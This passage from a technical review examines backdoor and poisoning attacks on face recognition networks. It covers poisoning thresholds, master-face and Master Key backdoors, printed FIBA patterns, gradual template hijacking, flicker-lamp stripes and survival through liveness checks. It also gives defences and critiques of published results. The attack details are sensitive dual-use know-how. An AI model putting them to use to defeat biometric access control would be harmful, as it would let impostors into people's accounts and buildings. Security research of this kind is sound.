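| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.4–4.2% |

The attack worked almost perfectly at a poisoning rate of 0.0005 but failed at 0.0001. The team attributes the failure to the network forgetting the trigger during batches that contain no poisoned images. At a rate of 0.0001, about nine in ten batches contain none, so the network trains on many clean batches after each one that teaches it the backdoor.

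This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. At 0.0005, 60% of the batches contained no poison, and the network learned the backdoor anyway. If forgetting is the cause, the network can still learn the backdoor with gaps of one or two clean batches, but not with gaps of about nine. Alternatively, 100 photographs per million may be too few, however they are spread out. Repeating the test with the same photographs and a different batch size would help separate the two explanations. The exact threshold is also uncertain, because the success rate was slightly lower at 0.001 than at 0.0005, which suggests some random variation between training runs.

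Chen, Liu and colleagues had about 90% success in a closed-set system with 57 poisoned images among 600,000, a poisoning rate just below 0.0001. The two experiments show that a threshold found with one network and training procedure should not be treated as a general safety limit, but they differ in too many ways to show that matching networks are harder to poison.

A dirty-label attack that poisons even 500 photographs per million would be easy to spot in the target's folder, but few people are likely to open that folder in a dataset of millions.

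### Why the two studies reached different results

Voth and colleagues found that conventional poisoning fails in open-set recognition, while Le Roux and colleagues found that poisoning alone succeeds. The results probably differ mainly because the teams poisoned different kinds of training. The conventional attacks by Voth and colleagues taught networks to classify at most 100 people. Le Roux and colleagues poisoned the large-scale training that produces a matching network, which used thousands of people and an objective that forces them apart. Their networks could also already recognise faces before the poisoning began.

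Large-scale training helps the attacker by keeping the network accurate on ordinary faces, which gives the owner no reason to discard it. It also treats the triggered faces as one more person and groups them as tightly as photographs of any real person. The margin that makes the system more accurate therefore also strengthens the backdoor.

The teams also measured success differently. Voth and colleagues measured how often the trigger produced a match with the target at several fixed false match rates. Le Roux and colleagues counted matches between two triggered faces. Triggered faces can be close together without being close to the target's ordinary photographs, so Le Roux's test may be easier to pass. It is the right test for an attack with an insider, but it would overstate the danger to a victim who enrolled normally.

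Their triggers also differed. The 100% success rates are for a patch in a fixed position and a pattern that covers every face in the same way, whereas Voth and colleagues tested objects that people might wear. Nobody has poisoned large-scale training with photographs of people in real sunglasses and measured the result at a strict false match rate. Le Roux and colleagues used a real object in a small camera test of a complete system, but for the training images they photographed the object separately and added it with software.

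### Matching one victim, an insider or everybody

An all-to-one attack lets many people in, but only as the insider. Other backdoors aim at a particular victim or at every enrolled user. In the broadest, the master-face attack, one face, or any face with the trigger, matches everybody in the database. *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) presents a version that responds to the attacker's own face.

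| Attack | Who gets in | Whom they match | What the attacker has to arrange |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | One chosen impostor | One chosen victim | Choose both people before training |
| All-to-one | Anyone with the trigger | An insider | Have the insider enrol with the trigger |
| Master face | Anyone with the trigger | Any enrolled user | Train the network to place triggered faces near everybody |
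| Master Key | The attacker, with no accessory | Any enrolled user | Control the training of the network that compares faces |

Unnervik's example of Mrs Balk and Mr Atkinson is a one-to-one attack. It needs no insider, but the network has to learn a new backdoor for each additional person the attacker wants to impersonate. A master-face attack would remove both restrictions and work even on people who enrol years after the training.

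Guo and colleagues attacked a Siamese network, which checks whether two face images show the same person. Two identical branches each convert one image into 1,792 numbers. The network takes the difference between each pair of corresponding numbers, and two further layers turn these differences into a probability that the images match. The system accepts the pair if the probability is above 0.5.

To plant the backdoor, the team took a small share of the training pairs, replaced one face in each pair with the attacker's and labelled the pair as a match. They assumed that the attacker controls the whole training process. They trained only the layers that make the final decision, leaving the two branches unchanged, and used more than 20 million pairs built from photographs of 8,077 people.

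Three members of the team each played the attacker in a separate experiment. Each supplied ten photographs for training and three new ones for testing, taken with different cameras and in different lighting, backgrounds and poses. The network then compared each test photograph with one picture of each of the 5,749 people in LFW, none of whom had appeared in the training data.

| Share of poisoned pairs | Success with one photograph | Success with three photographs |
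|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6–1.8% | 1.5–2.7% |
| 1% | 56.1–79.3% | 83.8–86.2% |
| 2% | 81.8–97.3% | 94.7–98.7% |
| 3% | 85.1–98.2% | 98.9–99.1% |

The ranges cover the three attackers and, in the middle column, their separate photographs. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 94.51% to between 93.14% and 94.36%. A second test, on 1,595 people in frames from online videos, gave similar success rates.

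Trying three photographs helped less than it would have if their chances of success had been independent. For the third attacker, at a poison rate of 1%, the three photographs succeeded 79.3%, 56.1% and 72.5% of the time. If these chances had been independent, at least one photograph would have worked for about 97.5% of the enrolled people, but at least one worked for only 86.2%. Some people were evidently hard to impersonate with any of the photographs. The least successful photograph showed the attacker from the side, while most of the training photographs were frontal, so the backdoor was sensitive to angle even without an accessory that could slip or catch the light.

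The trigger is unusually practical because the attacker carries nothing and looks like any other user. Only the attacker can use it in person, and an accomplice would have to show the camera a picture of the attacker's face. Guo and colleagues left this combination of a backdoor and a presentation attack for future work.

### Why one embedding cannot match everybody

The Master Key works because the network learns to compare face embeddings as well as to produce them. Its final layers can learn to output a match whenever one of the two embeddings belongs to the attacker. Most modern matching systems compare embeddings with a fixed formula, such as cosine similarity, which poisoned data cannot change. In those systems, the attacker would match everyone only if their embedding were close to everyone else's.

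Geometry makes it very hard for one embedding to match everyone in a database. Suppose the embeddings of the enrolled people are all at right angles to one another, which is roughly what good training aims for. The squared cosines between one embedding and each of theirs cannot add up to more than 1. At a threshold of 0.35, each match contributes at least $0.35^2\approx 0.12$, so one embedding can match at most eight people. Real embeddings are not perfectly separated, so one embedding could match somewhat more people, but not a whole database. The trigger moves only the attacker's embedding, since the enrolled users registered without it. The attacker could get around the limit by making the embeddings of ordinary faces crowd together, but the system would then mistake legitimate users for one another.

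Le Roux and colleagues' experiments fit this argument. They tried two ways of planting a master-face backdoor in the same five types of network. In one, they added the trigger to random photographs and shuffled the names. In the other, they kept the correct names and added a training penalty that grows with the distance between triggered and clean embeddings. This second method requires control of the training. The success rate never exceeded 15.2%.

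Even that figure probably overstates the effect, because some of the matches were likely ordinary mistakes. It comes from GhostFaceNetV2 on a dataset that compares frontal with side views, where the clean version of the network was only 92.3% accurate. On the other four networks, no master-face attack succeeded more than 6.3% of the time.

The networks trained with shuffled names also matched two people who both wore the trigger between 95.5% and 100% of the time, so the failed master-face attack worked as an all-to-one attack. This is probably because the trigger did not help predict the name, so the network learned to give every triggered face much the same embedding, one not close to any real person's. An insider who enrolled wearing the trigger would then have a stored embedding close to those of other people wearing it. The attacker does not need to choose a target identity for the poisoned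 photographs, as long as the network learns to treat people wearing the trigger alike.

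## Can a backdoor be planted through the camera alone?

A backdoor can be planted through the camera alone if the term covers a corrupted record in the database of enrolled faces as well as a corrupted network. In the all-to-one attacks described so far, somebody had to poison the network before an insider could usefully enrol with the trigger. In later attacks, the attacker skips that step and corrupts the stored face instead, by controlling what the camera captures when the system saves a picture. In tests with real people and real cameras, these attacks have succeeded anywhere from almost never to nearly every time, and one of the best-known has only been tried on edited photographs.

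### An insider enrols in a computed pattern

Chen, Shen and colleagues developed the Facial Identity Backdoor Attack (FIBA) from an experiment on 1,000 pairs of photographs, each pair showing two different people. When they covered the same part of both faces, a network's similarity score for the two people rose. Covering the eyes or nose raised it much more than covering the mouth or cheeks. A pattern worn over the eyes therefore hides much of what distinguishes two wearers and gives them a shared feature.

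The attacker computes a pattern $p$ that makes the following average as large as possible:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(f_\theta(x_i\oplus p),\,f_\theta(x_v\oplus p)\big)$$

Here $x_v$ is a photograph of the insider, $x_1$ to $x_N$ are photographs of strangers, and $\oplus\,p$ means the pattern is on the face. Further terms keep the colours smooth enough to print, soften the edges and are meant to help the pattern pass a liveness check. While computing the pattern, the software also shifts, tilts, recolours and blurs it to imitate a real camera. Against commercial systems, whose networks the attacker cannot examine, the software averages over five public networks.

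The pattern appears in both of the images being compared, which makes the attack much easier. An ordinary adversarial patch appears only on the impostor and has to make every wearer match one unaltered face. On one network not used to compute the patterns, strangers matched the insider 97.78% of the time when both wore the pattern and 0.20% when only the stranger did. The gap was much smaller on some other networks. The attacker also needs no photographs of the people who will later wear the pattern, so an insider could hand out copies to anyone.

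The team tested six networks on five insiders and 500 photographs of other people, using software to paste on the patterns. The success rate was 92% to 100% when they computed the pattern from high-quality celebrity portraits, but as low as 52% with pictures from other collections. Without the pattern, the networks matched strangers less than 2% of the time.

### Printed patterns in front of real cameras

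In the physical tests, five volunteers played insiders, each with a different pattern, and five others played attackers wearing printed copies. The team tested the 25 insider-attacker pairs on face-matching services from five companies. They enrolled the insiders both with an edited picture and with a photograph of the insider wearing the printed pattern.

| Service | Pattern pasted on by software | Uploaded enrolment, printed pattern at login | Printed pattern at enrolment and login |
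|---|---|---|---|
| ArcSoft | 100% | 24 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Face++ | 100% | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Alibaba | 99.6% | 15 of 25 | 14 of 25 |
| Tencent | 42.7% | 6 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Huawei | 18.6% | 4 of 25 | 2 of 25 |

Only the last column shows an attack made entirely through the camera. Enrolling through the camera instead of uploading a picture changed the result by at most two pairs, so most of the loss on Alibaba's service probably came at login. Printing may not explain all of the loss, because the digital test used different faces. The 25 pairs are also weaker evidence than 25 independent tests would be, because they involve only five patterns and five attackers, and one badly printed pattern could spoil five pairs at once.

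The team then tried three access-control devices with built-in liveness checks, an obstacle that Le Roux and colleagues later examined in complete systems. Attackers could adjust the pattern and try up to three times. They succeeded with 13, 25 and 5 of the 25 pairs on the three devices. (The paper gives the first figure as 42%, but 13 out of 25 is 52%.) The paper labels the devices inconsistently, so the results can't be tied to particular manufacturers. One device enrols people from uploaded pictures, so only the trials on the other two tested the camera route from start to finish.

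When the attackers added an ordinary face mask, all 25 pairs succeeded on every device. The mask hid the lower face and the pattern covered the eyes, so little of the wearer's face was visible. The pattern must have caused most of these matches, because each device had five insiders enrolled and an attempt counted only if the device picked the insider with the matching pattern. A device that confused masked people at random would pick correctly about one time in five. Such confusion may still have contributed, since the team reports no test of masked volunteers without patterns.

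### Lighting, angle and a patch worn only once

Chen, Shen and colleagues report that light and angle had little effect. On ArcSoft's service, the attack's success rate stayed above 95% from very dark to very bright conditions, and above 85% at angles of up to 20 degrees to either side. However, they made these changes in software, by pasting the printed pattern onto photographs of the volunteers and then altering the brightness and geometry. The test leaves out glare on the paper, shadows across the face and overexposure by the camera, so it provides little evidence of how well a printed pattern would work under a bright lamp.

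*UniID* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested a closely related attack in more realistic lighting. The insider wears a printed patch only while enrolling. The patch moves the insider's stored embedding towards the average of a few chosen accomplices' embeddings, and the accomplices then match it with bare faces. The team photographed 20 volunteers in normal indoor light, about 300 lux. With one accomplice, the attack succeeded 86% of the time on ArcSoft's system and 87% on Face++. With two, both of whom had to match, the rates were 47% and 41%. With three or more, they were at most 2%. This drop fits the geometry that defeats master-face attacks, since one embedding cannot be close to those of many different people.

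In tests under different real lighting, success stayed above 80% between 200 and 400 lux but fell to about 10% at 600 lux. The accomplices in those tests had bare faces, but FIBA's attackers would also have to show the camera a printed pattern, which strong light could wash out, so the reported immunity to lighting is doubtful.

Both attacks depend on someone enrolling with a conspicuous patch on the upper face. Wu and colleagues surveyed 52 users of face recognition, and about 85% said nobody had supervised their enrolment. That suggests attackers would have many opportunities to enrol this way, although a survey of volunteers can't show how enrolment works at secure sites.

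### Moving a stored face one login at a time

An attacker without an insider may still be able to change a stored face if the system keeps updating it. Some systems add pictures from successful logins to the stored record because people grow beards, buy glasses and get older. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) studied this practice in *Biometric Backdoors*. At the time, Apple's Face ID added a picture after a successful login if the picture was good enough, and after a failed login if the user promptly entered the correct passcode.

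The hypothetical attacker has one photograph of the victim and can sometimes access the victim's device. The attacker first logs in wearing coloured glasses, computed so that the network places the attacker's face near the victim's. The system accepts the login and stores the picture. The attacker then repeats this with glasses that are a little less of a disguise each time, until the system accepts the attacker without glasses while still accepting the victim.

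A simplified calculation shows why this takes several logins. Suppose the system compares each new face with the average of the stored embeddings and accepts it at a distance below 0.96, roughly the threshold for one network in the study. If the record holds $n$ pictures, one more accepted picture can move the average by at most

$$\frac{0.96}{n+1}$$

With ten pictures stored, the first false one moves the average by up to 0.087 and the second by up to 0.080. If the attacker's embedding is at right angles to the victim's, it starts 1.41 away, so the average has to move by about 0.45, which takes seven perfectly placed pictures.

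Other systems compare a new face with the closest stored picture. A single false picture partway between the two people can then be enough, because the attacker's face only has to be close to that picture.

The team tested both rules on 1,000 attacker-victim pairs, along with a third rule that learns a boundary around the stored embeddings. They counted an attack as successful once the system accepted at least half of the pictures of the attacker without glasses. The ranges cover three networks.

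| How the system compares faces | After 1 false picture | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the average of the stored pictures | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| With the closest stored picture | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| With a learned boundary | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

Giving more weight to recent pictures helped the attacker. Under the averaging rule, it raised success after three pictures to between 55% and 86%.

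Victims would have had little reason to suspect an attack, since the system rejected them hardly more often than before. This depended on the system never discarding old pictures. In earlier research, a system that did discard them rejected the real user more than 90% of the time after ten false pictures. That would prompt most people to enrol again, which would remove the attacker.

These results apply when the attacker knows the network. When the team designed the glasses using one network and attacked another, the success rate after ten attempts was between 5% and 30%, mostly because the glasses never produced a picture the system would accept.

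Lovisotto and colleagues also used software to add the glasses to photographs from a public collection, so nobody wore them. They favoured printable colours and designed each pair to work across many pictures of the attacker, but a real attacker would have to make new glasses for each step and land close to a chosen point every time. They acknowledge that this requires finer control than ordinary impersonation. Their study provides good evidence of what false updates do to a stored face, but much weaker evidence that a person could supply those updates through a camera.

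### Spotting updates that all pull the same way

The same team proposes a way to detect the attack. False pictures all pull the record towards the attacker, whereas the owner's pictures should vary in less consistent ways. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the average stored embedding and the $i$-th new one. The system calculates

$$\cos\theta_{i+1}=\frac{\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_{i+1}}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_{i+1}\|}$$

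and treats a high value as suspicious, because it means that two updates in a row point in nearly the same direction.

With the averaging rule, this method caught more than 99% of attacks at the second false picture, when the system still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's pictures without glasses. However, it also rejects some legitimate updates. The team tested over 1.1 million of these and set the threshold so that false alarms and missed false updates were equally common. Both rates were between 5.4% and 7.9% overall, depending on the network, but they reached 14.6% for updates in which the owner wore glasses. A new pair of glasses changes a face in a consistent direction, so the method is most likely to reject updates from people who need them because their appearance has just changed.

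The detector needs two updates. That may be too late for a system that uses the closest stored picture, because one false picture succeeded against such systems in 38% to 61% of cases. The tests also presented the false pictures one after another. On a real phone, the owner would probably log in between the attacker's visits, so comparing neighbouring updates could miss the pattern. Comparing each update with several earlier ones might solve this, but the experiments don't cover it.

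### A lamp that marks the victim's photograph

The attacks so far need an insider or repeated access to the device. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Light Can Hack Your Face!*, describe how an attacker could mark an unwitting victim's enrolment by installing a special lamp in the room where the victim will register.

The lamp works because many phone cameras and webcams record an image line by line instead of all at once. If the lamp switches on and off a few hundred times a second, the camera records some lines while the face is lit and others while it is dark, which leaves stripes across the picture. Flickering the red, green and blue light at different rates makes the stripes coloured. People can't see flicker much above 70 times a second, so the victim sees only steady light.

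The system stores the striped picture under the victim's name. Later, the attacker stands under a lamp with the same settings, and the shared stripes make the two faces look more alike to the network. The victim can still log in under normal light.

In simulation, the team added stripes to existing photographs and allowed each attacker three attempts. Coloured stripes succeeded 82% of the time on SphereFace, a public face-matching network, and 85% and 88% of the time on two commercial services. Stripes without colour succeeded only 17% to 65% of the time.

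The test with a real lamp used two phones and five people, who formed ten pairs. Each attacker again had three attempts, with the lamp about half a metre from the phone. The success rate ranged from 10% to 40%, or one to four of the ten pairs. Under normal light, none of the systems mistook any participant for another, so the stripes evidently had some effect. On one phone with SphereFace, the success rate was 20% with the lamp a metre away, and the attack failed at a metre and a half.

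Li and colleagues offer several reasons for the gap. They had tuned the lamp on a public photo collection with different faces and lighting. Real sensors add noise, and automatic exposure changes the width, colour and strength of the stripes. The attacker also can't control where the stripes fall, since that depends on exactly when the camera starts recording. Another likely reason is that the lamp was the only light in the main simulation. When the team added simulated room light, the stripes became fainter and the attack was generally less successful.

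### Is it a backdoor if the network is unchanged?

Le Roux and colleagues use "backdoor" only for altered networks, so they class FIBA as an adversarial example. FIBA leaves the network unaltered, and that network would give two people wearing the pattern similar embeddings even if no insider had ever enrolled. Amada, Liew and colleagues (2021) register a slightly altered picture that matches many people, and call it an adversarial example in *Universal Adversarial Spoofing Attacks against Face Recognition*.

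Chen, Shen and colleagues apply "backdoor" to the whole system, including the database. After one enrolment, the system admits anybody who wears the pattern but behaves normally for everyone else. From the outside, this is indistinguishable from an all-to-one attack on a poisoned network, and Le Roux and colleagues note that the two attacks work in the same two steps once the system is in use. Lovisotto and colleagues instead use the word because their attacker does the work once and then has lasting, inconspicuous access, like an intruder with a secret password. They don't require a separate trigger, since the attacker's own face is enough. Wu and colleagues say their patch "can be considered a special backdoor trigger", although people wear it only at enrolment and not when they use the access it creates.

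The narrow usage is better for choosing a defence. Scanning a network for tampering can't reveal FIBA, because FIBA doesn't alter the network, and Chen, Shen and colleagues agree that traditional backdoor defences don't apply to it. Deleting the insider's record would shut out everyone with that pattern. With a poisoned network, though, another insider could enrol with the same trigger. Replacing the network would remove a backdoor in its parameters but might not stop FIBA. If the operator recalculated the embeddings from stored photographs, the insider's photograph would still show the pattern, which often works on networks it was not designed for.

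The broad usage better describes the danger to a building or a phone, whose owner cares who gets in, not which file the attacker changed.

The lamp attack left SphereFace and the commercial services unaltered, so in those tests it counts as a backdoor only under the broad usage. But Li and colleagues also simulated a closed-set system that retrains whenever somebody registers. They added 20 striped pictures of the victim to the training data under the correct name, which amounts to clean-label poisoning. After retraining, attackers with coloured stripes matched the victim between 86% and 89% of the time within three attempts. Because retraining changed the network itself, this attack would count as a backdoor under both usages. It would require only access to the room, but the team tested the retrained network only in simulation, not with the real lamp.

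## Does the attack survive a complete system with a liveness check?

A backdoor that works almost perfectly on one network often fails in a complete system, usually because the liveness check rejects the face before the system tries to match it. The drop in the attack's success rate ranges from almost none to almost total, depending on the trigger and the liveness network.

Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) measured these losses in *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, which they later revised and retitled *SoK*. They built 20 systems by combining two detectors, two liveness checks and five embedding networks, and tried 15 attacks. No system had more than one backdoored network.

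Apart from a few camera tests, the experiments were digital. The team took 4,096 pictures of 256 people from CelebA-Spoof, a public collection of live faces and faces shown on paper or screens, and added the triggers with software. Half the pictures showed live faces and half showed fakes, which the team used only to test backdoors in the liveness check.

### Three pass rates multiplied together

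The survival rate is the share of triggered faces that get through the whole system. It is the product of the pass rates at the detector, the liveness check and the matching step:

$$\text{survival rate}=p_{\text{detected}}\times p_{\text{live}}\times p_{\text{matched}}$$

Take the small patch of random colours that succeeded 100% of the time when the team attacked the embedding network alone. Their example system combines a detector called MobileNetV1, a liveness check called AENet and the embedding network MobileFaceNet. There the patch gives

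$$0.990\times 0.205\times 0.978\approx 0.198$$

Of 1,000 people wearing the patch, the detector would find 990, the liveness check would accept about 203 of them, and about 198 would match the insider. The backdoor therefore still works on nearly everyone who passes the liveness check. That check accounts for most of the failed attempts, even though nobody had trained it to look for patches.

The 19.8% survival rate is for one attempt. Three attempts would succeed 48% of the time if they were independent, but the same face and patch will probably tend to fail for the same reason. The formula also assumes that the insider has already enrolled. If enrolment involves the same checks and the insider gets only one try, both pictures have to pass, and the whole attack has about a 4% chance of working.

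### Two mislabelled columns

In the revised paper's results for the example system, the false rejection rate of 96.0% listed for the clean liveness check on ordinary live faces is almost certainly an acceptance rate. A system that rejected that many live faces would turn away almost all its users. The first version of the study labels the corresponding averages as acceptance rates, and a companion paper by Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection*, gives a false rejection rate of 4.0% for the same two networks. The papers share six other rows, and in each one the two papers' figures also add up to exactly 100%.

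The embedding network's column for clean faces seems to have the same problem. The revised paper calls its 3.7% a false rejection rate, while the first version calls such figures false match rates. "False match rate" fits better, because triggers that have no effect on matching produce about the same figures as clean faces.

If so, one stranger in 27 matches somebody else without any trigger, which is far too many for a lock. Strangers with no trigger would have a survival rate of about 3.5% in the example system, and about 13% in the same system with the weakest embedding network. Most of the successful attacks have survival rates well above this level, but a stricter threshold might reduce those rates.

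### Which component is the best target?

The next table shows the main results for the example system. The stripes are a faint pattern across the whole face, or across the fake face when the attack creates one.

| Backdoored component | Trigger | Detected | Accepted as live | Matched | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector (shifted landmarks) | Stripes | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
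| Detector (fake face) | Stripes | 99.9% | 72.7% | 98.8% | 71.8% |
| Detector (fake face) | Solid patch | 99.9% | 32.9% | 98.8% | 32.5% |
| Liveness check | Stripes | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Liveness check | Glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Liveness check | Patch | 99.3% | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Embedding network | Stripes | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |
| Embedding network | Patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |

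Le Roux and colleagues conclude that the embedding network, which most earlier research attacked, may not be the most interesting target. In their detailed results, a backdoor in the detector had the highest survival rate in 16 of the 20 systems, and a backdoor in the liveness check had the highest in the other four. All 20 of these attacks used stripes, which a person can't easily wear.

### Backdoors in the detector

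The detector outputs a box around each face and five landmarks (the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth), and the team attacked both.

In the fake-face attack, the attacker puts a pattern somewhere in a training photograph and adds a false annotation that marks it as a face, with five evenly spaced landmarks. The trained detector then reports a face wherever the pattern appears. In the landmark attack, the attacker puts the trigger on real faces and rotates their annotated landmarks by 30 degrees. If $x$ and $y$ are a landmark's distances from the centre of the rotation, its false position is

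$$x'=x\cos 30^\circ-y\sin 30^\circ,\qquad y'=x\sin 30^\circ+y\cos 30^\circ$$

An eye 100 pixels from the centre moves by about 52 pixels. The alignment software turns the face until the false landmarks sit where the real ones should be. The liveness check and the embedding network then receive a crooked face, unlike those they were trained on.

In the companion paper, both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time under the best settings, and the detectors found clean faces about as well as before. The landmark attack was harder to plant. With 1% of the training images poisoned, it failed in every setting but one, where it worked 58.1% of the time, while the fake-face attack could still work at that poisoning rate if the pattern was large and solid enough. A landmark attack counted as successful when the predicted landmarks were closer to the false positions than to the true ones, so the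 rotation did not have to be exact. Another attack, which trained a detector to swap the left eye with the left corner of the mouth, worked 78.1% of the time.

Neither attack changes the embedding network, yet both can produce all-to-one matches. In the fake-face attack, the box contains the pattern and no face, so the system matches one picture of the pattern to another. An insider has to enrol the pattern first, and anyone who later looks at the stored crop would see that it isn't a person. A camera picture would usually also contain the real face of whoever is holding the pattern, so a system that keeps only the largest face might ignore the fake one.

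The landmark attack matched 98.3% of pairs in the example system, but the stripes may have contributed more to this than the misalignment. When the backdoor was in the liveness check and the landmarks stayed roughly in place, MobileFaceNet still matched 89.6% of pairs with stripes. IRSE50, a more accurate embedding network, matched only 21.0% of such pairs but 97.1% when the landmarks had moved, so misalignment apparently mattered a great deal for that network. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different pictures and perhaps stripes of different strengths.

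### Backdoors in the liveness check

The team poisoned a liveness check by adding the trigger to fake faces and relabeling them "live". In the first version of the study, they did this to 10% of the training images. When tested alone, the poisoned networks accepted every fake with any of four triggers. In the example system, the acceptance rate was 97.7% for stripes and 86.6% for a picture of glasses, but only 43.3% for a patch and 7.0% for TrojanNN, a finely detailed pattern computed from a network. The team suspects that alignment destroys TrojanNN's detail when it scales and turns the face.

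After passing the liveness check, an attacker still has to match another person's face. The embedding network has no backdoor in these tests, so the trigger has to make different faces look alike by itself. Stripes and large glasses do this fairly well, but the small patch doesn't do it at all. Its 2.9% match rate is slightly below the rate for strangers without a trigger.

The patch's survival rate of 1.2% probably understates what an attacker could do with it, because the survival rates count only matches between different people. The natural way to use a backdoored liveness check is to hold up a photograph of the victim together with the trigger. The photograph should match the victim's stored face, and the attack needs no insider. In the example system, about 43% of fakes with the patch got past the first two steps.

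Iwamatsu and colleagues poison liveness checks without any false labels. The attacker chooses one fake image, such as a face on a phone screen, and uses a neural network to hide its facial features in photographs of live people. The photographs look unchanged apart from small differences around the eyes and mouth, and they keep the correct label "live". A liveness check trained on them should accept the chosen fake while still rejecting others.

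The team tested this on two public video datasets, SiW (165 people) and OULU-NPU (55 people), and on two liveness networks, STDN and PatchNet. The average error in the next table is the mean of the rate of accepting fakes and the rate of rejecting live faces.

| Collection and network | Live images replaced | Chosen fake accepted | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
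| SiW, STDN | 50% | 100% | 12.68% | 19.06% |
| SiW, PatchNet | 60% | 100% | 2.56% | 1.98% |
| OULU-NPU, PatchNet | 80% | 43.33% | 8.37% | 8.00% |

The first row is less impressive than it looks. STDN had trained only on printed fakes and the chosen fake was on a screen, so the network had never learned to reject that kind. Its average error also rose by half, although the paper describes the change as almost nothing. In another SiW test, the attack on STDN became more successful only when the network's accuracy fell.

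On OULU-NPU, a different method of hiding the features succeeded 40% of the time when 60% of the live images were replaced, but it left visible stripes on the faces.

An attacker who can replace half of the live images controls much of the dataset and probably has easier options. Le Roux and colleagues needed far fewer images, but used labels that an inspector could recognise as false. Iwamatsu and colleagues also tested only recorded images. If an attacker showed the chosen fake to a new camera, glare and a different angle would change how it looked, and the liveness check might no longer accept it.

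### Why stripes survive and patches don't

In the example system, the patch did slightly better than the stripes at the detector (99.0% against 94.2%) and at the embedding network (97.8% against 95.3%). The stripes got through the whole system more often only because the clean liveness check accepted 79.4% of striped faces but 20.5% of patched ones.

A likely reason is that a pasted square has hard edges and flat texture, much like the paper and screens that liveness checks are meant to detect. Faint stripes leave most of the face's own texture visible. Making the fake-face patch half transparent raised its acceptance rate from 32.9% to 58.3%, which supports this explanation. But the liveness check accepted the patch in the landmark attack about 35% of the time with or without the same change.

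The choice of liveness network can matter more than the trigger. For each liveness network, the next table gives the lowest and highest survival rates across the ten systems that used it. The last row is FIBA, the attack that puts a computed pattern over the eyes and leaves all the networks unaltered.

| Backdoored component and trigger | Systems with AENet | Systems with MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
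| Detector: shifted landmarks, stripes | 81.7–93.9% | 0.7–1.6% |
| Detector: shifted landmarks, solid patch | 10.7–32.2% | 0.2–0.8% |
| Detector: fake face, stripes | 68.3–72.3% | 72.9–84.1% |
| Detector: fake face, solid patch | 31.8–43.1% | 1.9–4.4% |
| Liveness check: stripes | 19.3–91.5% | 18.5–84.9% |
| Liveness check: glasses | 20.0–68.0% | 15.0–54.0% |
| Embedding network: stripes | 35.9–78.3% | 34.8–68.6% |
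| Embedding network: patch | 17.7–19.9% | 19.8–20.8% |
| None: FIBA's pattern | 21.9–23.8% | 24.3–26.3% |

The striped landmark attack has the highest survival rate in the example system, 93.4%. Replacing only the liveness check reduces the rate to 0.9%. MobileNetV2 accepted just 1.6% of the crooked striped faces, whereas AENet accepted 97.6%, slightly more than its rate for clean live faces. The average survival rate across all 20 systems is about 46%, but no single system's rate is close to that.

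AENet is the better liveness check on some measures. With the example system's detector, MobileNetV2 wrongly rejected 14.6% of clean live faces, compared with 4.0% for AENet, and accepted slightly more of the faces with patches meant for the embedding network. An operator couldn't have predicted from ordinary tests which of the two would stop the landmark attack.

The success of attacks on the liveness check depended more on the embedding network. With the example system's detector and liveness check, striped fakes had a survival rate of 19.3% with IRSE50 and 87.9% with RobFaceNet, which also mistook ordinary strangers for one another most often. A more accurate embedding network therefore gives some protection even when the backdoor is in another part of the system.

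A backdoored network can work normally when tested alone but fail in a complete system. One backdoored version of GhostFaceNetV2 recognised faces normally in the standard tests, but in complete systems it matched almost any two people, with or without a trigger. The researchers suspect that the grey borders left by alignment set off the backdoor. Anyone who tried out such a system would quickly notice that something was wrong.

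The results for stripes are weak evidence of what an attacker could do in person, and Le Roux and colleagues themselves call such patterns hardly implementable in real life. The nearest physical equivalent is the flickering lamp that Li and colleagues used to put stripes across a camera's picture. It usually failed in tests with real people, and nobody has tried it on a network with a striped backdoor.

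### A quality check that seems to help the attacker

Some systems also reject blurred, badly lit or other unsuitable pictures. Le Roux and colleagues added such a quality check before the liveness check in the example system and tested three backdoors in the embedding network. The survival rate of the stripes fell from 71.3% to 29.8%, but the rate rose from 19.8% to 51.3% for the small patch and from 19.7% to 45.1% for a larger mask pattern.

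The quality check accepted 90.3% of the patched faces and the liveness check then accepted 59.4% of those, so about 54% passed both. In the earlier experiment without the quality check, only 20.5% passed the liveness check. Adding a check can't increase the share of faces that pass if the pictures, networks and thresholds stay the same, so something else must have changed between the two experiments. The detailed results for the other systems don't show what it was.

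The change for the stripes is suspect too. Most of the drop came from the embedding network, which matched 95.3% of pairs in the first experiment and 49.8% in the second, although it was supposedly the same network. The test is therefore poor evidence about how a quality check affects survival. It does suggest that this check is weak, since it accepted 70.2% to 90.3% of the faces with triggers.

### Printed patterns in front of a camera

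In the camera tests, Le Roux and colleagues printed the detector triggers on white paper and showed them to a webcam. The fake-face pattern reliably made the detector report a face. When an insider and an attacker used the same printed pattern, the survival rate was above 95%.

That is far higher than the digital results for a solid patch, which were 32.5% in the example system and never above 43.1%. Real paper may pass a liveness check more easily because it looks more natural than a square pasted in by software. The figure may also leave out attempts that failed at the liveness check, as its wording suggests: it applies if the insider and the attacker manage to enrol and log in with the pattern. It would then be close to a matching rate, and the digital matching rate was already 98.8%. The team does not report the number of attempts or the liveness network for this test.

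The printed landmark trigger worked less well. The detected landmarks flickered between their true and false positions, and the team did not calculate a survival rate. A system that examines one video frame might by chance pick a frame with the false positions, but they probably would not last long enough to pass a system that requires several consistent frames.

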